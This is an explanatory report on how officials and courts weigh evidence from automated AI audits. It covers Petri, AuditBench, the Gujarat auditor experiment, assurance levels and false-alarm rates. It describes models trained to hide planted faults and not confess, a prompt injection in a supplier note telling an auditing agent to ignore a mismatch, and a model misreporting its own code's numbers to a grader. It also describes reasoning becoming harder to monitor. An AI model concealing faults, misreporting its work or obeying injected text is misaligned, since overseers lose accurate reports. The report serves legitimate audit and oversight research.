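# How institutions and courts act on evidence from automated AI audits

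## From an automated audit to a public decision

An AI audit examines an AI system, or the company that builds or uses it, against a claim or a standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it more fully as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, so that others can be confident that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets applicable standards. The paper distinguishes two activities that an audit may involve. Evaluation measures a property of a system, such as how often it gives false medical information. Verification confirms a specific claim, such as how much computing power a company used in training. An audit's findings are its stated conclusions about a system or a company.

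In an automated audit, software, often another AI model, chooses the tests, runs them or judges the results. Developers have adopted these audits because AI systems now do more things than people can test by hand. The software produces many findings cheaply, but a finding alone does not oblige anyone to act. Before a company has to change or withdraw a system, someone with authority must check the finding, hear the company's side, decide, and take responsibility for the decision.

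### What the software does

Petri, an open-source tool that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2025, divides the work of an audit between people and AI models. A researcher writes a short instruction in ordinary language, for instance to find out whether a model will deceive its user to reach a goal. An auditor model then plans the test, invents a setting with documents and simulated tools, and converses with the model under test, adjusting to its replies. It can also rewind a conversation and try a different approach. A judge model scores each transcript for traits such as deception or flattery and selects the most worrying ones for people to read. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. People still choose what to test, but they don't have to write the instructions themselves. *Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs' guide to the current version,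 lists more than 170 ready-made ones.

*AuditBench* (2026), a study of how well different audit techniques work on models with hidden behaviours, gives an idea of the scale of an automated audit. It ran 106 of Petri's stock instructions three times against each model, which produced about 318 conversations per model, each of up to 15 turns. A judge model scored them all, and only the 50 highest-scoring conversations were available to the investigator, which was also an AI agent. Anyone who relies on an audit of this design therefore relies on the judge model's ranking, because the investigator never sees the other conversations. Anthropic called its first Petri results "very provisional", and *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that an auditor model's results can also depend on the background material it receives.

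Other automated audits are simpler. Suppose an employer uses a vendor's model to screen applications for warehouse jobs. An audit firm has an auditor model write 10,000 pairs of CVs that should differ only in the applicant's sex, submit them and count the answers. The hiring model passes 30 percent of the men and 21 percent of the women, and the firm reports that the model rejects women more often. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) traces this method to earlier studies that sent closely matched testers to, for example, the same landlord and compared how they were treated. It also describes the four-fifths rule from US guidelines of 1978, which treats it as harm when one group's hiring rate is below 80 percent of the rate for the most successful group. In this example, the women's rate is 70 percent of the men's, which is below that threshold.

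### Who orders an audit

Different kinds of audit can use the same software. In an internal audit, employees who did not build the system examine it. They get better access than outsiders, but Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) warn in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* that internal audits can give false reassurance, or "audit washing".

In a commissioned audit, the company hires an outside firm. AI labs have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

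Brundage and colleagues credit two government auditors, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release.

Academics, journalists and campaigners also audit systems uninvited, usually with no more access than the public has. Gender Shades, a published test of commercial face-analysis software, was one such audit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a year later the companies named in the audit had substantially cut their errors on darker-skinned women, while a company it had not named had made no such improvement.

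### Why a published score is not accountability

The companies named in Gender Shades improved their systems even though the audit had no legal force, which seems to be unusual. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Harvard study of November 2026, collected 1,120 findings about leading AI models from 449 reports. For 154 (86 percent) of the 179 findings that met its test for significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response. Policymakers had taken up 40 of 211 adverse findings in some form, and only one of those cases involved binding action. The study could count only responses that a company published and tied to the finding, so it missed any fixes made quietly. The true share of ignored findings is therefore probably lower, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

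Writers on algorithms often take their definition of accountability from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union by the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens. He defines it as "a relationship between an actor and a forum" in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a single journalist. Bovens chose "consequences" over "sanctions" because an ombudsman who cannot fine anyone may still get a wrong put right. But consequences must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information.

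Suppose the audit firm publishes its two percentages on its website. That meets almost none of this definition. The percentages describe what the model did, but the employer has not explained why it chose the model or kept it. Visitors to the website are not a forum, because Bovens requires an account directed at a specific body that can question the actor. A newspaper may report the story, and bad publicity does count as a consequence, but the employer breaks no obligation by staying silent. Even if the firm had published a good score, such as a ratio of 95 percent, an applicant could not have made anyone disclose which version of the model it had tested, or on what CVs.

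The definition also requires an actor who can answer for a decision, which a hiring model cannot do. The employer may blame the vendor, which may in turn blame the employer's settings. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. Courts and regulators often avoid it by holding the whole organisation to account without first establishing what each official did. When two companies are involved, someone still has to decide which company is responsible for which part.

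Forums also differ in power. Bovens lists at least five kinds (political, legal, administrative, professional and social) and notes that many audit offices can expose mismanagement and suggest improvements but must leave enforcement to parliament. *No One to Blame* (2026), which draws on interviews, identifies enforcing consequences as the critical bottleneck once someone has diagnosed a failure of accountability. Kun gives an example of how slow enforcement can be. Houston's school district used a private company's algorithm to rate its teachers, with jobs and pay at stake, and neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the software reached its ratings. Ending the practice took about ten years and required a court.

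### The accountability chain of 2024

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, asked for comments on AI accountability in April 2023 and received more than 1,440. Goodman (2024) wrote in the agency's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* that "disclosure alone does not make an AI actor accountable", and described accountability as a chain with three links. The first is disclosures, documentation and access to systems. These support the second, independent evaluation, which includes audits and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). Evaluation then feeds into the third, consequences through legal liability, regulation or the market.

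Bovens would agree with that sentence. The two accounts differ in the middle, where Bovens has a forum questioning an actor and the chain has an evaluation, which can go ahead without any response from the company. The chain has no separate link for a hearing or an appeal. It also counts the market among the consequences, which would do little for the women in the hiring case, because they are not the vendor's customers and cannot switch to another vendor.

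The NTIA report concentrated on the first two links in the chain. *Using Accountability Inputs* (2024), its chapter on the third, says it will address the matter only "briefly". Ojewale and colleagues found a similar imbalance in audit tools. They classified 390 tools and interviewed 35 practitioners, and found many tools for evaluating systems but far fewer for communicating results or pressing for change. NTIA's eight recommendations were part of the Biden administration's AI policy and are no longer current, but the chain is still a clear statement of what an audit is supposed to lead to.

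### The steps from finding to decision

The last link involves more steps than the chain shows. Legal systems merge or reorder some of them, and a case may end at any point, but someone must be responsible for each step.

| Step | Who holds the role | What is lost if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | The auditor who signs the report | Nobody can explain how the software reached the result |
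| Check | An examiner with no stake in the first result | The software's mistakes enter the case as facts |
| Legal trigger | The legislature, which writes the rule, and a named official who applies it | The report remains advice |
| Investigation | A regulator that can demand records | Only the company knows what happened to real people |
| Hearing | An official or panel separate from the investigators | The company and the people affected cannot contest the case |
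| Remedy | The regulator or a court | The faulty system stays in use |
| Appeal | A court or tribunal | An unlawful or mistaken decision stands |
| Public account | The head of the authority, before parliament and the public | Outsiders cannot tell whether the authority acted well, or at all |

In the hiring case, the audit firm's director signs the finding and a trade union sends it to the regulator. The regulator's technical staff rerun the tests and read the CVs. They find that in 2,000 of the 10,000 pairs, the auditor model gave the woman a gap in her employment but not the man. Without those pairs, the hiring model passes 30 percent of the men and 23 percent of the women, so the ratio rises from 70 to about 77 percent, still under four-fifths. But the rule concerns real applicants, and the applicants in any rerun of these tests would still be made up.

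Whether anything happens next depends on the law. A statute may require the employer to act once the ratio falls below a threshold, or it may only allow the regulator to open a case. It may also be too narrow to change what employers do. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* suggests that this is true of New York City's 2021 law on hiring audits. In the invented example, the regulator has a choice, and a named official opens a case and writes down why. Written reasons would have mattered even more if the official had declined, because the process would have ended there.

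The investigators demand a year of the employer's hiring records and the vendor's list of model versions. The model passed 900 of 3,000 male applicants (30 percent) and 440 of 2,000 female applicants (22 percent), so the real gap is close to the simulated one. The vendor had also updated the model a month after the audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that such a change can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks, so the investigators examine the periods before and after the update separately. The gap appears in both, and most of it comes from a score for night-shift availability that the employer had told the vendor to weight heavily. The investigators could not have found any of this without the records. *Accountability Capture* (2025) argues, in Bovens's terms, that any kind of record-keeping can support accountability if the records help an actor give its account to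 a forum.

At the hearing, an official who took no part in the investigation listens to the employer, the vendor and two rejected applicants. The employer argues that the warehouse runs at night. The applicants produce rotas in which nine out of ten shifts are during the day.

Audits usually offer a company less than this. In 2020 researchers audited pymetrics, a real company that screened job candidates for other firms, and agreed to give it 30 days to address any bad findings before they published. The company passed. Kun presents the case as accountability done well, but notes that the process skipped the debate stage and that the only sanction was publishing the results. Brundage and colleagues want audits to give companies a structured chance to correct factual errors. That would help with the employment gaps in the CVs, but whether the night-shift score is justified is a different kind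 of question, which an auditor has no authority to settle.

The official finds against the employer and orders it to stop using the score, reconsider the women it rejected because of the score, and pay a fine. The vendor must have the changed model tested again with new CVs, since it could have tuned the model to pass with the old ones. Kun treats changes to the system as a separate stage after the sanction, because accountability is meant to improve future conduct. The employer appeals, and a tribunal upholds the order but cancels the fine because the regulator relied on part of the audit log that the employer never saw.

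The regulator now changes from forum to actor. It publishes its decision, including the mistake in the automated audit, and its head appears before a parliamentary committee to explain why the fine did not stand. Bovens describes the same change of roles in parliamentary government, where a minister calls civil servants to account and then must answer to parliament. The committee can also ask how many other audit reports the regulator received that year and how many it never opened.

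## Appointing auditors and giving them access

Before an audit begins, people have to decide who selects the auditor, who pays, what the auditor may examine and who may publish the report. When an AI company commissions the audit, it usually helps make all four decisions. Brundage and colleagues describe contracts that each developer negotiates separately and that the public rarely sees. Some companies do not disclose the evaluator's name. If the vendor of the hiring model had chosen and paid the audit firm, the firm would have had a reason to choose a test the model would pass, because it would have wanted the vendor's business again the next year.

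The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a randomised experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to send a yearly audit of their emissions to the state's pollution control board. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The rules were strict on paper. The board recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. But plants reported paying only about 24,000 rupees for an audit. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. Auditors were presumably skipping some measurements.

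Working with the board, the researchers changed the rules for two years at about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within about ten days. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

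The colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 93 percent of these plants as within the legal limit, while the colleges found 59 percent above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported 29 percent of readings as compliant.

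The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the board's harshest penalties. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants that had not chosen them, so the improvement did not depend on honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

Some auditors still cheated under the new rules. 39 percent of auditors' readings for airborne particles fell just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the back-checks. The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another because, for example, without back-checks a plant could still secretly pay an auditor, however high the official fee.

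### What carries over to AI

The finding about incentives is the most likely to hold for AI, because it concerns how auditors behave when a client can choose and dismiss them, and AI auditors also have clients. Brundage and colleagues point out that paying auditors the same fee whatever they find is not enough, because they may still expect future work or continued access to depend on a favourable report.

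Back-checks are harder to copy for AI audits. A college could hold an instrument to the same chimney and compare its reading with a legal limit, but AI auditors have no generally accepted criteria that precise. Two competent auditors can test a model for deception in different ways and get different answers, and the company may have changed the model between the two tests. But if the auditor has saved the tests and the company has kept the old version of the model, automation lets a second auditor repeat all of the tests with little effort, instead of only a fifth of them.

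Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. In the first year, 42 audit firms worked at the plants in the experiment. Few people can audit the most advanced AI systems, and many of them own shares in the companies that build those systems.

The largest difference between the Gujarat experiment and AI auditing is probably enforcement. The Gujarat board could cut off a plant's water and electricity, and in the year before the experiment it had disconnected about 10 percent of the plants in the sample. Plants therefore had good reason to cut pollution once the board could expect accurate reports. An AI company that receives an accurate but unfavourable report may face no penalty, so better audits would not necessarily lead to safer systems. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors.

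### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit report should state how much confidence it deserves, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, the auditor sees more and relies less on the company's claims. The costs and dates below are the paper's rough estimates from January 2026, and the dates for the top two levels assume heavy investment in the methods.

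| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss | Cost and readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; obvious gaps in safety measures | Undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000; possible already |
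| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial view of the models' internals, samples of logs, incident records, staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of good test results | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year; possibly early 2027 |
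| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; checks on hardware, unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year; possibly late 2027 |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At both levels, the auditor assumes the company is not actively lying. An official should read "we found no evidence" in an AAL-1 report as a statement about one system, examined over a few weeks using what the company chose to show.

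To stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms, public disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between an auditor and a company it audits. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company, and audit firms should not depend heavily on one client. Other professions often set the threshold for dependence at 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees, but Brundage and colleagues concede that AI may need a higher one because there are so few clients. They would require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit only at AAL-3 and above.

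Gujarat's auditors were making up readings even though the state already had certification, compulsory rotation and a threat of expulsion. This is a reason to doubt that disclosure and waiting periods will be enough at the lower levels, where the company can still choose and pay the auditor. The proposed "auditor of auditors", which would inspect audits and revoke accreditation, is closer to the back-checks. Brundage and colleagues also called for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in how the market develops.

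### Grading an auditor's independence

ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard from 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify companies' systems for managing AI. It requires these bodies to be impartial, and it treats impartiality as a matter of people and money. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that this definition is too narrow when the auditor is itself an AI system. They score an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three questions.

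Audits can be scored from 0 to 3 by who controls the auditor. An audit scores 0 if the operators of a system review their own work, 1 if another team in the same reporting line reviews it, and 2 if the company hires an outside firm. It scores 3 only if someone other than the company appoints and pays the auditor, and the auditor has an enforceable right of access. On this scale, the Gujarat experiment moved auditors from 2 to 3.

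Another criterion is whether the auditor and the audited system share technical components, such as the underlying model, since two systems with the same model tend to miss the same things. An auditor that uses the same version of the model and the same tools as the audited system scores 0, and one that uses a different version of that model scores at most 1. The score also cannot exceed 1 if the company will not disclose what its system runs on. To score 3, the auditor must either share no components trained on data with the audited system or use fixed checks that outsiders can repeat without the company's help.

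The remaining score depends on who could have altered the evidence. The system's own account of what it did scores 0, and ordinary logs, which the provider could rewrite, score 1. Signed logs that an outside witness has registered score 2, because any later change would be detectable. Records score 3 only if they come from secure hardware that also prevents the provider from inventing them.

The grade is the lowest of the three scores, on the reasoning that anyone who wants an undeserved good report needs only one weakness. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit of an AI agent that compares a company's invoices with its orders and deliveries and flags mismatches. The company's internal audit team has a second agent, from the same model family as the first, repeat the comparison using the provider's logs. Control scores 1 because the team belongs to the company. The shared model family scores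 0 and the logs score 1, so the grade is 0, no better than if the first agent had reviewed itself.

For example, a supplier might hide an instruction in a note that the first agent reads, telling it to ignore the mismatch. Text that deceives the first agent will probably deceive a second agent built on the same model. The second agent also could not tell if an employee later edited the log. An outside firm could instead check records produced by secure hardware, using another vendor's model and a simple rule-based program. The firm would score 2, 3 and 3, for a grade of 2, and could reach a grade of 3 only if someone other than the company appointed it.

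Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate that the internal audit would find and report only 5.9 percent of the faults it could in principle detect. This figure is calculated from two assumptions, not measured. They assume that 90 percent of the first agent's misses have a cause that also affects the second agent, which leaves the second agent catching about 9.9 percent of those misses. They also assume that the team reports 60 percent of what the second agent catches, which reduces the 9.9 percent to 5.9 percent. When they varied the two assumptions, the result ranged from 2.0 to 15.7 percent.

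The single grade also hides how well an audit finds each type of fault. In the same model, an internal team with a different vendor's AI and secure records finds at least 51.6 percent of the faults of every type. An outside audit that scores 2 on all three questions has a higher grade but finds as little as 45.8 percent of some types. These figures are no more reliable than the 5.9 percent, but they are a good reason to publish all three scores. The question about shared components is useful even without the calculations. If one version of Claude audits another, the audit can score no more than 1 on that question, whoever commissions the work.

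### When access makes the difference

Auditors usually ask to see more of a model than its answers. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how much this access helps, and whether more data or computing power can make up for having less of it. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied the number of queries each auditor could make, its size, and how many of the audited model's internal layers it could see.

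In the simplest task, the auditor estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers built 1,650 small models and allowed between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. For the larger auditors, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Because the gap is a difference between the model's answers, those answers already contain most of what the auditor needs. A firm that tests a hiring model with 10,000 pairs of CVs may not lose much by lacking access to the model's internals, provided the vendor gives it honest answers.

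When a developer might report answers dishonestly, auditors needed access to the model's internals to do better than guessing. In this task, which used 1,500 small models, a dishonest developer sometimes reported the model's answer to a different question from the one the auditor had asked. An auditor that saw only final answers scored about 0.50, where 0.50 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, and neither more queries nor more computing power helped. Access to the model's internals raised the average score by nearly 0.2.

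The last task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts but no view of the internal layers scored 0.90, while one with 100 transcripts and a view of a single layer scored 0.92. An auditor with both the 3,000 transcripts and the layer scored 0.98. Access to deeper layers added very little. Even the best-equipped auditors did badly on kinds of lie they had not trained on, where their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and more data or access sometimes made the results worse.

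Goyal and colleagues conclude that companies and auditors can negotiate over access, since a company that will not reveal its model's internals might offer more queries instead. That trade seems reasonable for measuring discrimination, but it would be a poor one for an auditor who suspects the company of faking its answers. Two of the three tasks used very small models, and the researchers knew the right answers in advance, so the results are a better guide to which resource matters than to how much of it a real audit would need.

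### Trade secrets and publication

Companies have good reasons to limit access. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders can use even ordinary queries to copy a model's abilities, extract its training data or find ways around its safeguards. Someone who obtained the model itself could run it without safeguards. Brundage and colleagues accept that the danger is serious and report that thieves have already taken research from at least two leading AI companies. An auditor with several clients might also carry information from one competitor to another.

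They reply that other industries manage similar risks. Auditors can work on the company's premises or on devices it monitors, under confidentiality agreements with penalties for leaks. In mergers, "clean teams" examine a competitor's secrets and take no part in business decisions that the secrets could influence. Secure hardware could go further by hiding the model from the auditor and the auditor's tests from the company. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. If a company refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against the company.

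Control over what outside evaluators publish remains disputed. Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control out of concern that findings could reveal trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control.

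A company can fairly ask an auditor to leave out a training method or a security weakness. OpenAI had a much broader right over METR's report on the 2026 Hugging Face incident. It could remove anything that was not already public, which covers nearly everything an auditor learns inside a company. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted version and giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator. Giving it to a regulator matters more than giving it to the board, since a regulator can check whether a deletion protected a secret or only the company's reputation.

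### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works for an outside organisation but has much the same access to a company's systems, staff and documents as an employee. In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies promised to host such evaluators. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the same month, recommends that embedded evaluators work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter and have a clear way to escalate serious concerns.

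The main argument for embedding auditors is that some risks arise long before the public can use a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the Hugging Face incident, which arose at a much earlier stage of development than outside evaluators usually test. Outsiders also cannot see whether a company monitors the AI agents that its own staff use. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it hopes to do the work itself, but the argument fits Goyal and colleagues' finding that auditors could detect faked answers only from the inside.

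Companies still decide how much of the promised access to give. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including Apollo and METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) approved of the choices but judged that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. Companies can also turn evaluators away. In *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, Semafor (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit what was then its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

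The Forum's letter says that companies should not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings. These conditions would still let a company choose its evaluator and pay a fixed fee, so the arrangement would score at most 2 for control on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale.

Charitable funding makes evaluators less dependent on the companies but can create other ties. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the Forum's members grew with money from effective altruism, a movement whose donors prioritize AI risk, and that the same people sit on several of their boards. Curi (2026) reports similar criticisms of evaluators in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. Such ties do not prove any finding wrong, but evaluators who share funders may also share a view of which risks deserve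 attention, so a company could embed several of them without getting a second opinion.

Gujarat's auditors had the access they needed to take accurate readings inside plants, but many reported false ones. Embedding evaluators in a company without changing who appoints them could repeat that failure at much greater expense. If an audit relies only on outsiders, they may honestly report answers that the company has faked. Independent outsiders who can run many queries are probably the better choice for auditing discrimination in hiring, but audits of hidden training runs or the internal use of AI agents need someone inside.

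A regulator could itself assign the evaluators embedded in companies, pay them from a levy on those companies, and have outside auditors repeat a sample of their tests. Several US bills would require audits or put government evaluators inside companies, but for now the companies choose their evaluators. The Gujarat auditors skewed their reports towards compliance, as their clients wanted. If embedded evaluators feel the same pressure, officials should give more weight to a bad report than to a good one when the company chose the evaluator.

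## Checking how far an automated finding can be trusted

An official who receives an automated finding usually doesn't know how often the software is wrong. To check the finding, the official can repeat the test, ask for its false-positive and false-negative rates, have a person read the transcripts behind the finding, and examine the system by a different method. If the audit found nothing wrong, the official should also ask whether the model could detect that it was being tested.

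### Repeating the test

A language model can produce different outputs from the same prompt, and a different output may change the auditor model's next prompt. Two runs of the same audit can therefore end in different findings.

*AuditBench* illustrates how much an audit's result can depend on luck. The researchers planted faults in AI models and had an investigator agent look for them 16 times per model with each set of tools. One model had learned to be sceptical about AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent identified this fault in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, and in 15 of 16 with either of the two best tools. An official who reran the weaker audit once would probably have missed the fault.

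Luck can also make a sound system look bad. If each run has a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm, and the runs are independent, 16 runs have a 56 percent chance of raising at least one. The official should therefore ask how many times the auditor ran the test and what every run found, and should decide before any rerun how many runs have to agree.

Rerunning an audit does not expose an error that the software makes every time. In the invented hiring case, a rerun with the same CVs would not have revealed the employment gaps that the auditor model had written into some of the women's CVs. The regulator's staff had to read the CVs to find the gaps.

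### How often an auditor finds planted faults

Measuring a detection rate requires knowing in advance which systems are faulty, so *AuditBench* plants the faults. It covers 14, such as flattering users, inventing citations, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers trained 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, four for each fault, by combining two ways of teaching the fault with two ways of training the model not to admit to it.

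The investigator agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens (very roughly 19,000 words) and then had to name ten possible faults. Another AI model compared these guesses with the planted fault, and the run counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

With ordinary chat, 35.5 percent of runs succeeded. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent. It used a helper model to write many different fragments of text, which the model under test then continued outside the usual chat format.

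These averages combine results that differed widely between groups of models. The tools' average success rate was 51.3 percent on the easiest group, which had learned their faults from documents describing those faults. It was 22.2 percent on the hardest group, which had learned from sample conversations and had stronger training against confessing. No tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on that group. The researchers do not know which group is more like the advanced models auditors will face in future, so an official cannot assume that a real audit finds 58 percent of faults.

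Two other features of the study affect the estimate in opposite directions. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and an agent built on one of the much stronger models of late 2026 would probably find more. But planted faults may be easier to find than faults that arise by accident during ordinary training. An official should ask what detection rate was measured for the auditor model that produced the finding, and when.

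The success rate also doesn't account for false accusations, so a run with one right guess and nine wrong ones counts as a full success. The agent must always name ten faults, so it would name ten even for a model with no faults. Some tools also created false leads. One of them, meant to make models more honest, often led them to admit to faults they did not have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3 percent. Before anyone could use such an agent to accuse a real company, they would need a rule for when it should report no fault and a measure of how often it breaks that rule.

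### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a regulator audits 1,000 systems, of which 20 are faulty. With a detection rate of 58 percent, the audit flags about 12 of the 20. If it also wrongly flags 5 percent of the 980 sound systems, that adds 49 more. Of the roughly 61 flagged systems, only about 12, or one in five, are faulty.

The 5 percent false-flag rate is an assumption, but in this example it matters more than the detection rate. At that rate, even if the audit found all 20 faulty systems, 71 percent of its alarms would be false. If it found only 58 percent of the faulty systems but had a false-flag rate of 1 percent, more than half of its alarms would be correct.

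The share of alarms that are right also depends on how common faults are. If 200 of the 1,000 systems were faulty, the original audit would flag 116 of them and 40 sound ones, so about three in four alarms would be right. An alarm therefore deserves more weight when the official already has a reason to suspect the system, such as complaints from users, than when it comes from a check of every system on the market. How sure an authority must be before acting depends on the remedy it is considering, and courts have their own rules about which findings they will consider.

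Auditors can measure a false-flag rate by testing systems that people have good reason to think are sound. An auditor who tests 59 such systems without a false alarm can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 5 percent, provided the 59 resemble the systems in the real audit. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 percent takes 299 systems without a false alarm. Ghanem and Al-Bander want audit reports to give the false-flag rate beside the detection rate whenever someone has measured the auditor's performance.

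Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested a monitor that searches test records for cheating by AI models. Its staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms. They then ran it on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand, to estimate how many cases it missed. AISI describes its counts of cheating as lower bounds. The examples people found may also have been easier to detect than average, in which case the monitor misses more cases than estimated.

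An automated judge can make two kinds of error, rejecting good work and approving bad work, and the rate of one without the other can be badly misleading. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from the National University of Singapore, describes an experiment in which 14 language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty computer programs and then judged the feedback. Most of the models approved nearly all of it, correct or not. Such a judge almost never rejects good work, so it would look excellent to an official who saw only that error rate. A high general ranking did not predict that a model would judge well.

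When nobody has planted any faults, auditors can compare their findings with problems that other people found independently. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* for software that looks for mistakes in benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that researchers use to test AI. The maintainers of one benchmark had proposed corrections for 21 problems. The software found 14 of them, or 17 counting partial matches.

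### Reading the transcripts

A person who reads the transcript behind a finding can check whether the event happened, whether the judge model interpreted it correctly, and whether the test itself caused it. Faults in tests are common, and a model can fail a faulty task without having done anything wrong. Wang and colleagues ran their software on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it flagged 25.7 percent of the tasks for a major fault, such as a wrong answer key or instructions that left out something the grader required. Among tests of safety and alignment, it flagged 42.2 percent.

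These flags are also automated findings, so human reviewers checked a sample of 56 major ones. They fully confirmed 73 percent, or 91 percent counting partial matches. That is far higher than the one in five in the regulator's sweep, probably in part because faults are so common in benchmarks. The reviewers also checked 25 findings from a version of the software that had read records of AI agents attempting the tasks, and fully confirmed 92 percent. Those 25 all came from one benchmark, so the comparison is rough, but it is consistent with findings being more reliable when the auditor has seen what happened.

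Skimming a transcript may not be enough to check an automated finding. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes looking through work by Claude Fable 5.2 that an automated grader had marked as cheating. The model's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed to have a bug. A closer reading showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code and that the grader was right. A reviewer needs the code, files and logs as well as the conversation, because the model's account may be false.

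Transcripts may also reveal less as models improve. In tests described in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models solved mathematics problems without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student competitor about 40 minutes, while the limit for models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. If a model can do this, a reviewer may see a harmful action in the transcript but no trace of the reasons for it. In the technical report behind these results, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

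Reviewers should read some of the transcripts that the software did not flag. In *AuditBench*'s Petri runs, for example, they could read a random sample of the conversations that never reached the investigator to see what kinds of problem the judge model had ranked too low.

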